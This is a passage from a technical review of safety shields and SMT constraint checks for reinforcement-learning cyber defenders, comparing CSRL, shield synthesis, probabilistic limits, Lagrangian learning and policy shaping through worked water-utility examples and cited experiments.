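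It is not enough to tell an engineer that the winning region is empty, because the cause could be the rules, the network or an exaggerated picture of the attacker. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of environment moves that forces a violation. For two steps, with $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the environment's moves and $b_0$ and $b_1$ for the system's, the query is

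$$\exists a_0, a_1\ \ \forall b_0, b_1:\ \neg(\varphi_0 \land \varphi_1)$$

Here $\varphi_0$ and $\varphi_1$ state that the rules hold at each step. A sat answer comes with a list of moves that defeats every possible response. If the answer is unsat, the program tries three steps, then four, up to a limit.

The first example resembles the earlier one with $x$ and $y$. If $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be above 1, and if $x$ is 2 or more, the current $y$ must be below $x$. The program finds that the environment wins by setting $x$ to 1 and then 2, because the second $y$ would have to lie strictly between 1 and 2, and no whole number does. An engineer can see at once how to repair the rules, for instance by relaxing the second one to allow $y$ to equal $x$.

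For the directory servers, the explanation would be "compromise A, then compromise B". Given this sequence, the utility could speed up reinstallation, allow a compromised server to stay online for one turn, or buy a third server. With three servers and a two-turn reinstallation, the defender can reimage each server as the intruder compromises it and always keep one clean server online.

Some attacks have no fixed list of moves, because the right move depends on what the defender has just done. The query then has to alternate between the two sides: there is an attacker move such that, for every defender response, there is another attacker move, and so on. If a safety rule is unrealizable, this search will find an explanation given enough steps, but the alternation makes it much slower than searching for a fixed list. In tests on eight industrial specifications, the fixed-list search was practical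 up to 100 steps, while the alternating search usually got no further than 10 and never beyond 20.

The explanation can also show that the model is unrealistic. In another example, a shield is meant to keep a drone away from obstacles in the wind. One explanation is a steady wind too strong for any response. Another is a wind that changes direction between steps in a way that real wind would not, which can be fixed by restricting the modelled wind. An engineer at the utility should be slower to restrict the modelled attacker in the same way, because an attacker may do things that look unrealistic because nobody expects them.

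### Shields for chance outcomes

A safety game treats every possible event as if an opponent had chosen it. Even if a reinstallation fails only once in a thousand attempts, the opponent can make it fail at the worst moment, and that alone may leave the winning region empty. A probabilistic shield instead estimates how likely each action is to lead to a violation and blocks those that are too risky.

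Take the two directory servers with the two-turn reinstallation, and suppose that the intruder attacks every turn but succeeds only 10% of the time. A has just been compromised. If the defender reimages A now, B has to survive one attack before the danger passes, so the risk of a violation is 10%. If the defender isolates A now and reimages it next turn, B has to survive two attacks, and the risk is

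$$1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$$

A shield with a 15% limit would permit the reimaging and block the isolation. In the ordinary safety game, the two actions are equivalent because the attacker could win after either one.

A fixed risk limit can still leave the defender with no permitted action. A 5% limit would block both actions, even though doing nothing breaks a rule immediately. To prevent this, a designer can permit any action whose risk is at most, say, 1.5 times that of the safest one available. At least one action then always passes, even if it is dangerous.

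This kind of shield does not guarantee that the defender will never break a rule, and the risks it allows add up over repeated incidents. It also relies on probabilities, which are easier to estimate for failed reinstallations than for attacks. An intruder who finds a better exploit can raise a probability from 10% to 90% overnight, so it is safer to assume the worst-case attacker choices and use probabilities only for events that nobody controls.

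Combining probability with numerical rules is harder still. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez et al.) lists probabilistic settings as future work. Its method currently guards against every input the environment could choose, however unlikely.

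## What the guarantee assumes about the network and the attacker

The case for putting a solver between the policy and the network rests on a short argument: every action the defender executed passed the solver's check, so the network is safe. For CSRL, the argument can cover only the requirements checked before execution. Even for those, it works only if five other things are true:

- The written requirements cover everything the owner cares about, and each formula means what its author intended.
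- The solver receives the true state of the network.
- Each action has the effects that the model gives it.
- The attacker can do only what the model allows.
- No action reaches the network without passing the check.

The solver cannot confirm any of these, because it works only with the formulas and values it receives.

### Requirements that are missing or wrongly written

Dutta and colleagues concede that knowing all the constraints at the start is generally infeasible, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that CSRL guarantees them all. Their constraint learner can add some of the missing constraints, but only after repeated harm, and it can also add false ones.

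Some rules only approximate what the owner wants. Dutta and colleagues mention an administrator's command to keep at least 20% of resources free to avoid hardware failures. A solver can enforce that minimum, but hardware can still fail with 30% free.

An engineer can also write the wrong formula. Suppose the water utility's rule is that operators can always reach at least one server, but the engineer writes "at least one server is switched on". The check would then pass even if the only running server were behind a blocked link and operators couldn't reach it.

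If the formulas describe the links as well as the servers, the engineer can find this mistake by having the solver search for a case in which every rule holds but the operators cannot reach either server. But this search finds only the failures that someone thinks to check for.

### When the solver receives a probability

The defender often has only an estimate of the network's state. Suppose the utility allows at most one healthy device to be wiped at a time, and the defender proposes reimaging five devices, each compromised with probability 0.9. The expected number of healthy devices among them is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which passes a limit of 1. But the chance that two or more are healthy is

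$$1 - 0.9^5 - 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.081$$

The action therefore passes the check with an 8.1% chance of breaking the rule.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits on an expected total, limits on the probability of a violation, and limits that must hold with probability one. If the model has finitely many outcomes, a limit of the last kind has to hold even in the worst outcome the model considers possible. For the number $N$ of healthy devices wiped, the limits could be

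$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le 1 \qquad\quad P(N > 1) \le 0.05 \qquad\quad N \le 1 \text{ in every possible case}$$

With the same probability of 0.9 for each device, they differ widely in how many devices the defender may reimage at once:

| Limit on healthy devices wiped | Most devices reimaged at once | Chance of wiping more than one healthy device |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number at most 1 | 10 | 26% |
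| At most a 5% chance of more than 1 | 3 | 2.8% |
| Never more than 1 | 1 | 0% |

The limit on the expected number is the easier of the two probabilistic limits to give to a solver. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the defender reimages device $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the device is compromised. The formula $\sum_i (1-p_i)x_i \le 1$ is then linear. The limit on the chance of a violation generally involves multiplying unknowns, but here it reduces to a cap of three devices because the probabilities are equal.

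The 8.1% figure depends on the devices' conditions being independent. If a faulty software update made all five look suspicious, they might all be healthy or all be compromised. The expected number of healthy devices wiped would still be 0.5, but in 10% of cases the defender would wipe five healthy ones.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a strict enough limit on an expected value can also limit a probability, but the two limits are not equivalent. The chance of wiping two or more healthy devices is at most half the expected number of healthy devices wiped, so keeping that number at or below 0.1 keeps the chance at or below 5%, even if the devices' conditions are linked. But this limit lets the defender reimage only one device at a time, when reimaging three would also keep the chance within 5% if the conditions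 were independent.

The limit on each decision must be stricter when the defender makes many of them. Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of any violation in an episode is at most the expected number of steps with a violation. If the utility expects 20 such decisions in an episode and wants at most a 5% chance of any violation, it can allow 0.25% per decision. When the defender reimages two devices, the chance that both are healthy is 1%, which exceeds this limit, so it can again reimage only one at a time.

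*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much damage can vary under a limit on its expected total. In its example, a program can keep collecting reward, but each unit of reward brings a unit of damage. Under a hard limit of 5, the best policy causes exactly 5 units of damage in every episode. Under an expected limit of 5, the paper's policy continues with probability 5/6 at each step and earns the same reward on average, but its damage exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes.

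A limit on an expected value suits costs that average out, such as the utility's monthly electricity bill. It works poorly for a circuit breaker that trips the first time the detectors draw too much power, yet CSRL's energy check before execution limits an expected value. Dutta and colleagues argue that deterministic limits on uncertain behaviour tend to be too conservative. Their concern is reasonable, because a worst-case limit would make the utility clean five almost certainly compromised devices one by one while the intruder kept moving.

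### Tracking an intruder through packet counts

CSRL does not calculate the probabilities that such limits need, because its policy acts directly on risk scores. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a defender that does calculate them. The paper's test network resembles the water utility's. It has three supervisory computers and two controllers, which run two water tanks.

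Every 30 seconds the defender receives six packet counts. One covers traffic between the subnets, one covers each of the three supervisory computers' traffic with the office network, and one covers each of the two controllers' traffic with the supervisory network. The defender can then take no action, reset one computer, reset one tank process or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its address and credentials, which shuts the intruder out but can briefly interrupt the plant.

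The defender uses the counts to estimate how far the intruder has got on each computer, from not yet discovering it to inspecting it for ways to control the tanks. It makes this estimate with a particle filter, which keeps 500 guesses about the state of the whole network. At each step, the filter updates every guess using a model of what the intruder and defender do, then favours the guesses that best fit the new counts. If the intruder has access to a given computer in 450 of the 500 guesses, the defender puts the probability of access at 0.9.

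To learn which counts go with which events, Le and Stadler attacked a replica of the network and recorded 40,000 periods over 14 days. Collecting about 2,000 records for each of their model's 52,500 combinations of network state and defender action would have taken roughly 100 million periods, so they assumed that the counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at the time. Under this assumption, an inactive intruder on a computer produces the same counts as no intruder, so the defender has to detect the break-in while it is happening.

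Le and Stadler trained the defender with PPO in a simulator, which took about an hour, then ran it on the replica for 20 episodes against each of three scripted attackers. One took the shortest route to the tanks, one explored the network first, and one avoided recently reset machines. The defender's total costs were close to those of a defender that could see the true state. Two versions that received only recent packet counts, without the particle filter, did worse against all three attackers. The main defender's results differed between the simulator and the replica, which Le and Stadler had expected because the model is only an approximation.

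### What a check on those estimates could establish

Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work. Currently, only a penalty discourages their defender from causing interruptions. It loses 3 points for resetting a tank process and 10 for every period in which a process stays corrupted. They also study a simple rule-based defender that resets a process when the expected penalty for corruption passes a threshold based on the reset penalty. If that threshold is 3 points, it resets the process at a 30% chance of corruption, when the process is probably fine.

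A solver could enforce a rule that the defender may reset a process only if the probability of corruption is at least 90%. A passed check would show that the reset complies with the rule according to the defender's estimates, but not that the process is corrupted, or even that the defender is right nine times out of ten when it estimates 90%. Researchers can measure that accuracy on a replica, where they know the true state, but it may differ on another network or against another attacker. Le and Stadler did not study how well their model works in either case.

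The form of the estimates also limits what a solver can check. The KTH policy receives a separate probability for each computer and process, which is enough to calculate the expected number of healthy machines in a reset. To calculate the chance of resetting more than one healthy machine, the check would need the 500 full guesses, because they record which conditions occur together. But 500 guesses are too few to cover rare cases reliably. If they were independent draws, a state with a probability of 0.2% would be missing from all of them about 37% of the time.

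The estimates also depend on knowing how the attacker behaves. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* notes that the filter's model of the network includes the attacker's behaviour. The defender therefore had a description of its opponent when it came close to full visibility.

In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer the attacker's hidden actions in CAGE 2. The models identified the action and its target host 95% of the time for an attacker that heads straight for the operational server, but only 78% of the time for one that works through the subnets in turn. Their training data included the attacker's true actions, which a defender on a real network would not have.

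A shield can work without probabilities by considering every state that remains possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that earlier work on shields for reinforcement learning had not dealt with hidden states. The shield in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) permits an action only if every state the system could be in afterward is in the winning region.

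Packet counts are noisy and rarely rule out a state completely. If the shield can never rule out that a computer is clean, a rule against resetting clean computers forbids every reset. The shield's guarantee also depends on its model of the system. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), the model has to include every transition that can occur in the real system.

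### Actions that take longer than the model assumes

In Le and Stadler's model, the attacker and defender act at the same moment and their actions take effect immediately. Le and Stadler acknowledge that real actions take different amounts of time and have delayed effects. Even on their replica, a reset controller gets a new address, which the supervisory computers must receive before they can communicate with the controller again.

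Two permitted actions can together violate a constraint if they take longer than modeled. Suppose the utility requires at least one of its two pump controllers to stay in service, and in the model a reset finishes within one 30-second step. The solver approves a reset of the first controller and, one step later, a reset of the second. If each reset really takes 90 seconds, both controllers are out of service for a minute. The defender can prevent this by treating the first controller as out of service until it is confirmed to be running.

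The model also assumes that resetting a machine always removes the intruder. If the intruder survived, the particle filter would still mark the machine as clean in all 500 guesses, and a solver using those guesses would treat it as safe to rely on.

### Attackers that the model leaves out

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) tested two strong CAGE 2 defenders against an attacker that gains abilities the defenders have never met. The defenders were CardiffUni, which won the original contest, and KEEP, a more recent design. Neither of the contest's two scripted attackers ever disrupted the operational server when facing either defender.

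Potteiger and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defender. Some had an extra action that floods a machine with traffic, some had a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%, and some had both. The table gives the share of steps in which the trained attacker disrupted the operational server:

| Attacker's actions | CardiffUni | KEEP | KEEP after retraining |
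|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| With flooding | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0 |
| With stealthy exploits | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| With both | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0 |

CardiffUni failed even against an attacker with no new abilities, so it had apparently learned to beat two scripts rather than to defend the network. These defenders had no solver. A shield built from a safety game would have accounted for every move in the original model, including those that beat CardiffUni, but not for flooding or stealthy exploits. Similarly, the look-ahead for the utility's two directory servers assumes that the intruder can compromise only one server per turn, so an intruder who can compromise both at once defeats it immediately.

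Retraining helped a lot and made KEEP only slightly worse against the scripted attackers. But the researchers had to know about the new actions before they could train an attacker to use them. They also tested the retrained defender against the attackers it had trained with, and an attacker trained against the new version might find other weaknesses.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

No model will include every attack, but a defender can monitor for signs that its model no longer fits. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) built such a monitor for a CAGE 2 defender. The defender is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines learned components with explicit rules. Its rules form a behaviour tree, a fixed structure of conditions and actions that the defender works through at each step.

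The monitor records which observations followed each combination of observation and defence action in training. Samaddar and colleagues collected 10,000 episodes of 100 steps for each of the two scripted attackers. While the defender runs, the monitor raises an alarm if the latest transition never occurred in the training data or if its estimated probability is at or below a chosen threshold.

They tried several thresholds on 1,000 new episodes with each attacker. With a threshold of zero, which flags only transitions that never occurred in training, the monitor flagged 15 episodes with the attacker that works through the subnets and 1 with the attacker that heads straight for the server. With a threshold of 0.00001, it flagged all 1,000 episodes with the first attacker and 782 with the second. Most ordinary episodes contain at least one rare transition, so they kept the threshold at zero.

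In the next test, the attacker began by working through the subnets and switched to the direct route at a random time. The monitor raised an alarm one step after the switch. The defender restored the affected machine to a known safe state and then changed to a policy trained for the direct attacker. Each episode then had at most two unfamiliar transitions. When the defender changed policy without restoring the machine, the network kept moving into unfamiliar states.

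Samaddar and colleagues then removed everything the defender had learned about the direct attacker. The monitor still detected the switch promptly, but the defender had no suitable policy, so unfamiliar transitions continued in much greater numbers. The researchers intend for human experts to take over in such cases.

This is a useful warning that the estimates behind a constraint check may be wrong. A defender could respond to an alarm by replacing limits on expected values with worst-case limits and calling an engineer. However, the supposedly unknown attacker used the same actions as the known one, in the same simulator. The monitor might also miss a stealthy exploit that escapes detection 90% of the time, because the exploit would often produce no unusual observation.

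### Actions that bypass the solver

Restoring the utility's last working server would break a rule, even though the design treats Restore as the safe action. The monitor's automatic emergency actions therefore need to pass the solver's check too.

The same applies to every other source of network changes, including engineers' commands, scripted playbooks and other learned defenders. Suppose two defenders ask at the same moment to isolate different servers. Each request passes because the other server is still running, but together they cut off the operators. The utility can prevent this by sending all requests through one checkpoint that handles them one at a time and treats approved actions as already done.

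An intruder may also attack the constraint checker itself. In CAGE 2, the defender's host is in the same subnet as the enterprise servers it protects. On a real network with that layout, an intruder who took over the host might be able to send commands without any check. Unverified actions can also get through if the software allows them when the solver times out.

### Prohibitions that shelter an intruder

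A constraint can work exactly as written and still help the attacker. If at least one of the two servers must always stay reachable, the defender may not isolate an intruder on the second while the first is down for maintenance. Dutta and colleagues describe how CSRL might learn never to cut a particular connection because doing so always causes an intolerable loss. It would then leave that connection open even if an intruder were using it.

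Limits on probability can also help an intruder avoid removal. If the defender may reset a machine only when it is 90% sure of a compromise, an intruder quiet enough to keep the estimate at 80% can stay on the machine. A worst-case limit makes staying even easier, because the defender would have to be certain of the compromise before resetting. None of the attackers used to test CSRL or the KTH defender tries to exploit such limits, so it is unclear how much this would matter in practice.

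The simplest remedy is to make the prohibition apply less often, for example by bringing the first server back quickly or buying a third. Another is to grade the constraint, so that a small interruption is allowed under strict conditions. The utility's rule could become

$$(t = 0) \lor (t \le 2 \land p \ge 0.95 \land m) \lor h$$

Here $t$ is the number of minutes without a reachable server, $p$ is the estimated probability that the last server is compromised, $m$ means staff are running the pumps by hand, and $h$ means an engineer has approved the action. The defender can cut off an intruder for up to two minutes without waiting for approval, but only if staff are already running the pumps by hand.

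An intruder could exploit the exception by making a healthy server look compromised, so that the defender cuts it off. The damage is limited because the exception applies only when staff are already running the pumps. A person decides on longer interruptions, which fits existing practice. Le and Stadler note that security guidelines for industrial systems leave responses to intrusions largely to human operators.

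Human approval takes time, so the defender needs a permitted action while it waits. The request also has to travel over a channel the intruder does not control. When the engineer approves an exception, the solver should relax only the rule it covers and keep checking the others, so that permission to isolate the last server does not also allow the defender to exceed the power limit.

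## Gains and costs compared with unconstrained learning

A constraint check takes computing time and modelling work, and it sometimes blocks the action that would have stopped the attack. But it may also help the policy learn, because less of the training is spent on actions that violate the network's constraints. The evidence on this trade-off for CSRL is the simulation that Dutta and colleagues ran on networks of 100 and 200 devices.

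### The CSRL experiment

The simulated network resembles a smart grid, and three kinds of attacker try to spread through it. The naive attacker works from $N$ randomly chosen machines it already controls. The stealthy attacker uses half as many, picks them strategically and generates lower risk scores. The aggressive attacker is just as stealthy but works from $N$ machines.

The defender has 14 actions. Six raise or lower the risk threshold by one of three amounts and then reimage devices. Another six raise or lower the share of a device's detectors that are on, again by one of three amounts. The last two are to reimage devices and to do nothing.

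The policy uses a coarse description of the network. Six levels for the share of compromised devices and three for the number of active detectors give 18 ordinary states. Two terminal states mark the end of the attack and the attacker's victory. With 14 actions, the policy must learn about 252 combinations of ordinary state and action, few enough to fit in a small table. CAGE 2, by comparison, has a 52-bit observation and 145 actions. Dutta and colleagues leave scaling to larger problems for future work.

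The reward for each step is

$$R(s,a) = -b_r C_r - d_r C_i + H_t I_w - H_g C_v$$

Here $b_r$ is the number of healthy devices reimaged and $d_r$ is the total number reimaged. $H_t$ is 1 if the attack ends and $H_g$ is 1 if the attacker reaches its goal; each is otherwise 0. The three $C$ terms are penalties, and $I_w$ is the bonus for ending the attack. With invented values of 5 for $C_r$, 1 for $C_i$ and 100 for $I_w$, a defender that ends an attack by reimaging four devices, one of them healthy, scores −5 − 4 + 100 = 91.

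CSRL checks expected energy use and the minimum number of detectors per device before an action. After the action, it checks actual energy use and the loss from reimaging healthy devices. Dutta and colleagues do not give the limits, the costs or the value of $N$.

Against every attacker on both networks, the defender passed a normalised reward of 80% within 110 training episodes of 1,000 steps each. It learned fastest on the larger network, where it reached 87% against the stealthy attacker within 50 episodes. Normalised reward is a share of the highest reward the defender achieved against the same attacker on the same network, so these percentages measure how close it came to its own best performance, but not how good that performance was.

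In the tests, the trained defender removed the aggressive attacker from every device within 25 to 27 steps, although it used relatively expensive actions. The stealthy attacker lasted longer. All attacks ended within 100 steps, except some by the naive attacker on the larger network, which lasted up to 175 steps.

Attackers reached their goal of holding at least half of all devices in far fewer than 1% of cases. By this measure, an attacker that held 99 of the 200 devices before the defender removed it counts as defeated. The same attack model generated both the training and test scenarios, so the result may not hold against other attackers. CardiffUni's CAGE 2 defender also beat familiar scripted attackers, but failed against one trained to exploit it.

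### What could explain the reward gain

Dutta and colleagues also ran the defender without the pre-execution check. The defender earned more reward with the check in every case, with gains ranging from 17% against the naive attacker on the larger network to 70% against the stealthy attacker.

This result is odd, because a check only takes options away. The reward has no term for energy, so a perfectly trained defender that may exceed the energy limit should score at least as well as one that may not. It could even run extra detectors and see more. There are at least three possible explanations for the gain:

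- The defender without the check learned more slowly and had not caught up. The check would then be a real aid to learning.
- The defender without the check received penalties for its violations, and these count in its score. Part of the gain would then measure the violations themselves.
- The simulator refused to run too many detectors at once, so the defender without the check wasted steps on commands that did nothing. With the check, it could propose another action within the same step.

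Dutta and colleagues do not explain how the version without the check treats violations, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right. The size of the gain is also ambiguous because they divide the rewards by the bonus for ending an attack. If the bonus is 100, a 70% gain could mean a relative rise, such as from 50 to 85, or a rise of 70 points, such as from 20 to 90.

Dutta and colleagues do not count constraint violations for either version. This is the most serious omission, because the check is meant to prevent them. They also do not report solving times, the number of training runs, or how much the results varied between runs.

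That variation can be very large. Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders with each reward they studied. One test used a 50-node network in the Yawning Titan simulator and varied the order of the attacker's and defender's turns. The best defender trained on the goal-only reward left an average of 0.94 nodes compromised, but the average over all 25 was about 27. With only one training run, the same method could have looked very good or very bad.

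### Letting training set the price of a violation

Dutta and colleagues do not compare CSRL with constrained reinforcement learning, which builds a limit on violations into training. The most common kind, Lagrangian learning, charges a price for each violation and adjusts it as training goes on. The learner has to maximise the expected return $J_R$ while keeping the expected cost of violations $J_C$ at or below a limit $d$. The policy maximises

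$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

and after each round of training the program updates the price $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The penalty on violations rises while they exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, and the step size $\eta$ determines how fast it changes.

In the earlier water utility example, isolating the last server stops an attack worth 100 points but leaves the operators without a server for four steps, while killing the intruder's process scores 48. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.1 steps without a server per incident, the penalty per step without a server starts at zero, and the step size for updating it is 1. The policy prefers isolation at first, so each round adds 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 to the penalty. After four rounds the penalty is 15.6, isolation scores 100 − 4 × 15.6 = 37.6, and the policy switches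 to killing the process. The penalty then falls by 0.1 per round until it drops below 13 and isolation scores higher again.

From then on, the policy isolates the server in about one round in 40, which averages to the permitted 0.1 steps. The method therefore meets its limit but still breaks the utility's rule occasionally. Its advantage over a fixed penalty is that nobody has to guess how large the penalty should be. If the utility doubles the value of stopping an attack, the penalty automatically rises past the new threshold of 25.5.

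Kim and colleagues tested a Lagrangian version of PPO on their navigation robot. The best models from 50 training runs collided with an obstacle in 5% to 9% of episodes. Two fully trained ordinary PPO policies, whose reward deducted a point for each collision, collided in 3%. Success rates were about the same (85% to 88% for the Lagrangian models, 87% and 88% for ordinary PPO). Kim and colleagues describe the Lagrangian method as a marginal improvement, but these figures do not support that. The method may not be worse either, because the collision rates varied by up to 6 percentage points. Results from a robot avoiding obstacles are also weak evidence about a defender facing an intruder.

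### When blocking speeds up learning

Constraint checking helps a learner most when a careless action ends the episode. Without the check, an untrained policy fails early and rarely gets far enough to find out what earns a reward. The check blocks the actions that would end the episode, so the policy can continue.

Alshiekh and colleagues saw this effect in 2017 with a simulated car that had to drive around a block and restarted after every crash. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the one without, which was still crashing at the end of training. In another test, a controller had to keep a water tank from overflowing or running dry. The controller found the best policy either way, but much sooner with the shield.

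Large penalties did not have the same effect as the shield in one grid world, where a learner with heavy penalties for unsafe moves and no shield never reached the top reward. Some of the shield's advantage there came from corrections that each let the learner update its estimates for at least two actions instead of one. In *Seaquest*, a submarine video game, the shield enforced rules about when to surface but did not affect how well the agent learned.

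More recent tests with PPO gave similar results. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present a software library that connects shields to standard training programs. They tested it on two grid tasks, with five training runs per setting. In one task, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava and has a 10% chance of sliding sideways. With shields that set a risk limit of 1% or 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Ordinary PPO lost a point for each fall and eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept falling throughout training.

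The other task has an adversary that patrols a fixed route and tries to catch the agent. The shield allowed no risk of capture, even if the adversary moved in the worst possible way. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary reliably, although it lost a point each time it was caught. A network defender would find such a shield harder to use, because it depends on knowing where the adversary is.

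The shielded learners in these comparisons start with an advantage because a person has already described which situations are dangerous. The learning curves don't include the time this takes. Pranger and Könighofer call the effort considerable, and their library removes this work only for its own grid worlds, where it generates the model automatically.

### When blocking removes the best defence

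If the utility forbids the defender from isolating its last server, the defender has to kill the intruder's process instead, which works only half the time. Under the utility's scoring, the rule lowers the score by 12 points per incident, from 60 to 48. The utility may accept this loss, but the loss serves no purpose if the solver's information is out of date and the first server has already been back online for a minute.

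Blocking actions can also leave a poor policy stuck. Kim and colleagues removed the distance sensors from one of their fully trained robots, which then collided in 78% of episodes and reached its target in 22%. Adding a shield prevented the collisions, but the robot still reached its target in only 40% of episodes. In the rest it ran out of time, often while moving back and forth. A network defender stuck in this way would break no rules but would fail to stop the intruder.

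Adding the rule against repeated actions raised the robot's success rate to 47%, and substituting the permitted action closest to the proposed one raised it to 69%. About 1% of episodes then ended in a collision, which Kim and colleagues attribute to gaps in what the robot could sense. For the four policies that kept their sensors, two fully trained and two partly trained, the collision shield removed all collisions and hardly affected the success rate.

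Blocking helped much more when the policy had never learned about the danger. In a second task, four agents had to swap sides without getting too close to one another, but their training did not include the distance rule. Without a shield, they broke the rule in 35% to 49% of episodes. With a shield, they never broke it, and their success rate rose from 53–66% to 93–97%.

### Changing the reward or adjusting the trained policy

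A constraint check would be less necessary if a better reward produced safe behaviour by itself. Under the goal-only reward that Bates and colleagues tested on CAGE 2, attackers gained full control of machines in the enterprise subnet 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times under the standard reward. The average number of compromised machines fell slightly, from 1.41 to 1.29.

But in the worst 5% of results, the goal-only reward averaged 3.11 compromised machines, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. A requirement that must always hold has to hold in those worst cases too, so a better overall average is not enough. Bates and colleagues did not test any constraint check, although they suggest that future training could limit the worst 5% directly.

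Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, leave the trained policy as it is and adjust its choices during use. They added three priority servers to CAGE 2 and left them out of the reward. The defender picks its actions from a mixture of two policies:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}$$

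The first is an ordinary PPO policy. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, favours actions that protect the priority servers. An adaptive version sets $\alpha$ to 1 when it observes an attack on a priority server and to 0 otherwise. For comparison, Mujtaba and colleagues also trained defenders with a reward bonus for protecting these servers.

The results below are for defenders told to protect confidential data on a network of 16 hosts. The damage score covers only the priority servers, and lower is better.

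| Defender | CAGE reward | Steps spent on protective actions | Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no defensive action | −3,199 | 0% | 0.61 |
| Ordinary PPO | −588 | 0% | 0.61 |
| Equal mixture | −991 | 53% | 0.29 |
| Protective policy alone | −3,648 | 100% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive mixture | −970 | 52% | 0.28 |
| PPO trained with a large bonus | −723 | 90% | 0.27 |

Ordinary PPO protected the priority servers no better than a defender that only watched, because its reward did not account for them. The protective policy alone scored worse on the CAGE reward than doing nothing, and it protected the servers barely more than the equal mixture did.

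On this network, the defender trained with a bonus offered the best compromise. Mujtaba and colleagues report that this method collapses on larger networks. With 46 hosts, the collapse is much clearer in the share of steps spent on protective actions, which was only 55%, than in the damage score, which was 0.32, close to the adaptive mixture's 0.31. The defender also lost slightly fewer points than the mixture.

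Policy shaping can lower an action's probability but does not block the action. If the PPO policy isolates the last server with probability 0.6 and the protective policy never does, an equal mixture still isolates it with probability 0.3. The adaptive version reacts only after an attack on a priority server has succeeded, so it is closer to CSRL's post-execution check than to its pre-execution check.

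Applying a rule only when needed helped against an attacker that ignored the priority servers. The adaptive defender scored −731, almost the same as ordinary PPO's −729, while the protective policy alone scored −2,964.

### Five approaches side by side

The table compares five approaches: learning with no term for the requirement, a fixed penalty or bonus in the reward, Lagrangian learning, a one-step SMT check and a shield built in advance. An asterisk marks a result from robots or games with no supporting evidence from cyber defence. "No data" means the studies compared here did not measure that quantity. The figures come from different tasks, so only those from the same task are directly comparable.

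| | Unconstrained | Penalty or bonus | Lagrangian | One-step SMT check | Synthesised shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in training | No data | Continued throughout* (Pranger and Könighofer) | No data | No data | None in a five-host model (Hsain and Almuhammadi) |
| Violations in use | 35–49% of episodes, four-agent task* (Kim and colleagues) | 3% of episodes, navigation task* (Kim and colleagues) | 5–9% of episodes, navigation task* (Kim and colleagues) | No data | 0–1% of episodes, navigation task* (Kim and colleagues) |
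| Final reward | −588 on 16 hosts (Mujtaba and colleagues) | −723 on 16 hosts (Mujtaba and colleagues) | About the same success rate as PPO* (Kim and colleagues) | 17–70% higher than without the check (Dutta and colleagues) | At least as high as without a shield* (Alshiekh and colleagues) |
| Data needed | 500,000 steps on 16 hosts (Mujtaba and colleagues) | 2.5 million steps on CAGE 2 (Bates and colleagues) | No data | 110,000 steps to pass 80% of its own best (Dutta and colleagues) | Less than without a shield in most tests* (Alshiekh and colleagues) |
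| Decision delay | None added | None added | None added | No data | A table lookup, after up to 2 seconds of preparation* (Alshiekh and colleagues) |
| Modelling work | The reward | The reward and a weight for each violation | A cost and a limit for each requirement | Formulas and estimates of each action's effects | Formulas, network behaviour and attacker moves |

The zero for the five-host model follows from Hsain and Almuhammadi's training setup, which kept both sides inside the winning region. It applies to a real network only as far as their model matches that network.

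### How long a decision can wait

A slow check gives the intruder time to act. A test by Bates and colleagues, which did not involve a solver, suggests how much a late response could matter. In Yawning Titan, the attacker normally moves once before each defender move. When the researchers varied the order of turns, the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. Across networks of 2 to 50 nodes, the average number of compromised nodes rose from 5.7 to 13.2 for defenders trained on the standard reward, and from 0.9 to 6.9 for those trained on the goal-only reward. Some of this increase probably comes from the unpredictable timing rather than from the extra attacker moves.

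Shields built in advance do most of their computation before the defender runs. Alshiekh and colleagues built theirs in 2 seconds or less. Pranger and Könighofer calculate the risk of every action in every state once and store the results, so the defender only has to look them up. But this requires a list of every state, which restricts their current software to small problems.

A solver that runs during use avoids the list but has no fixed response time. Kim and colleagues do not consider their solver-based shield real-time and describe computing time as an open problem. The time available depends on the defender. Du and Kiekintveld's defender receives new observations every five seconds, and Le and Stadler's every 30. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per query, checking all 14 CSRL actions would take 0.14 seconds, which fits easily within either interval. The risk is that an occasional query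 takes a thousand times longer, or 10 seconds, which would exceed the five-second interval.

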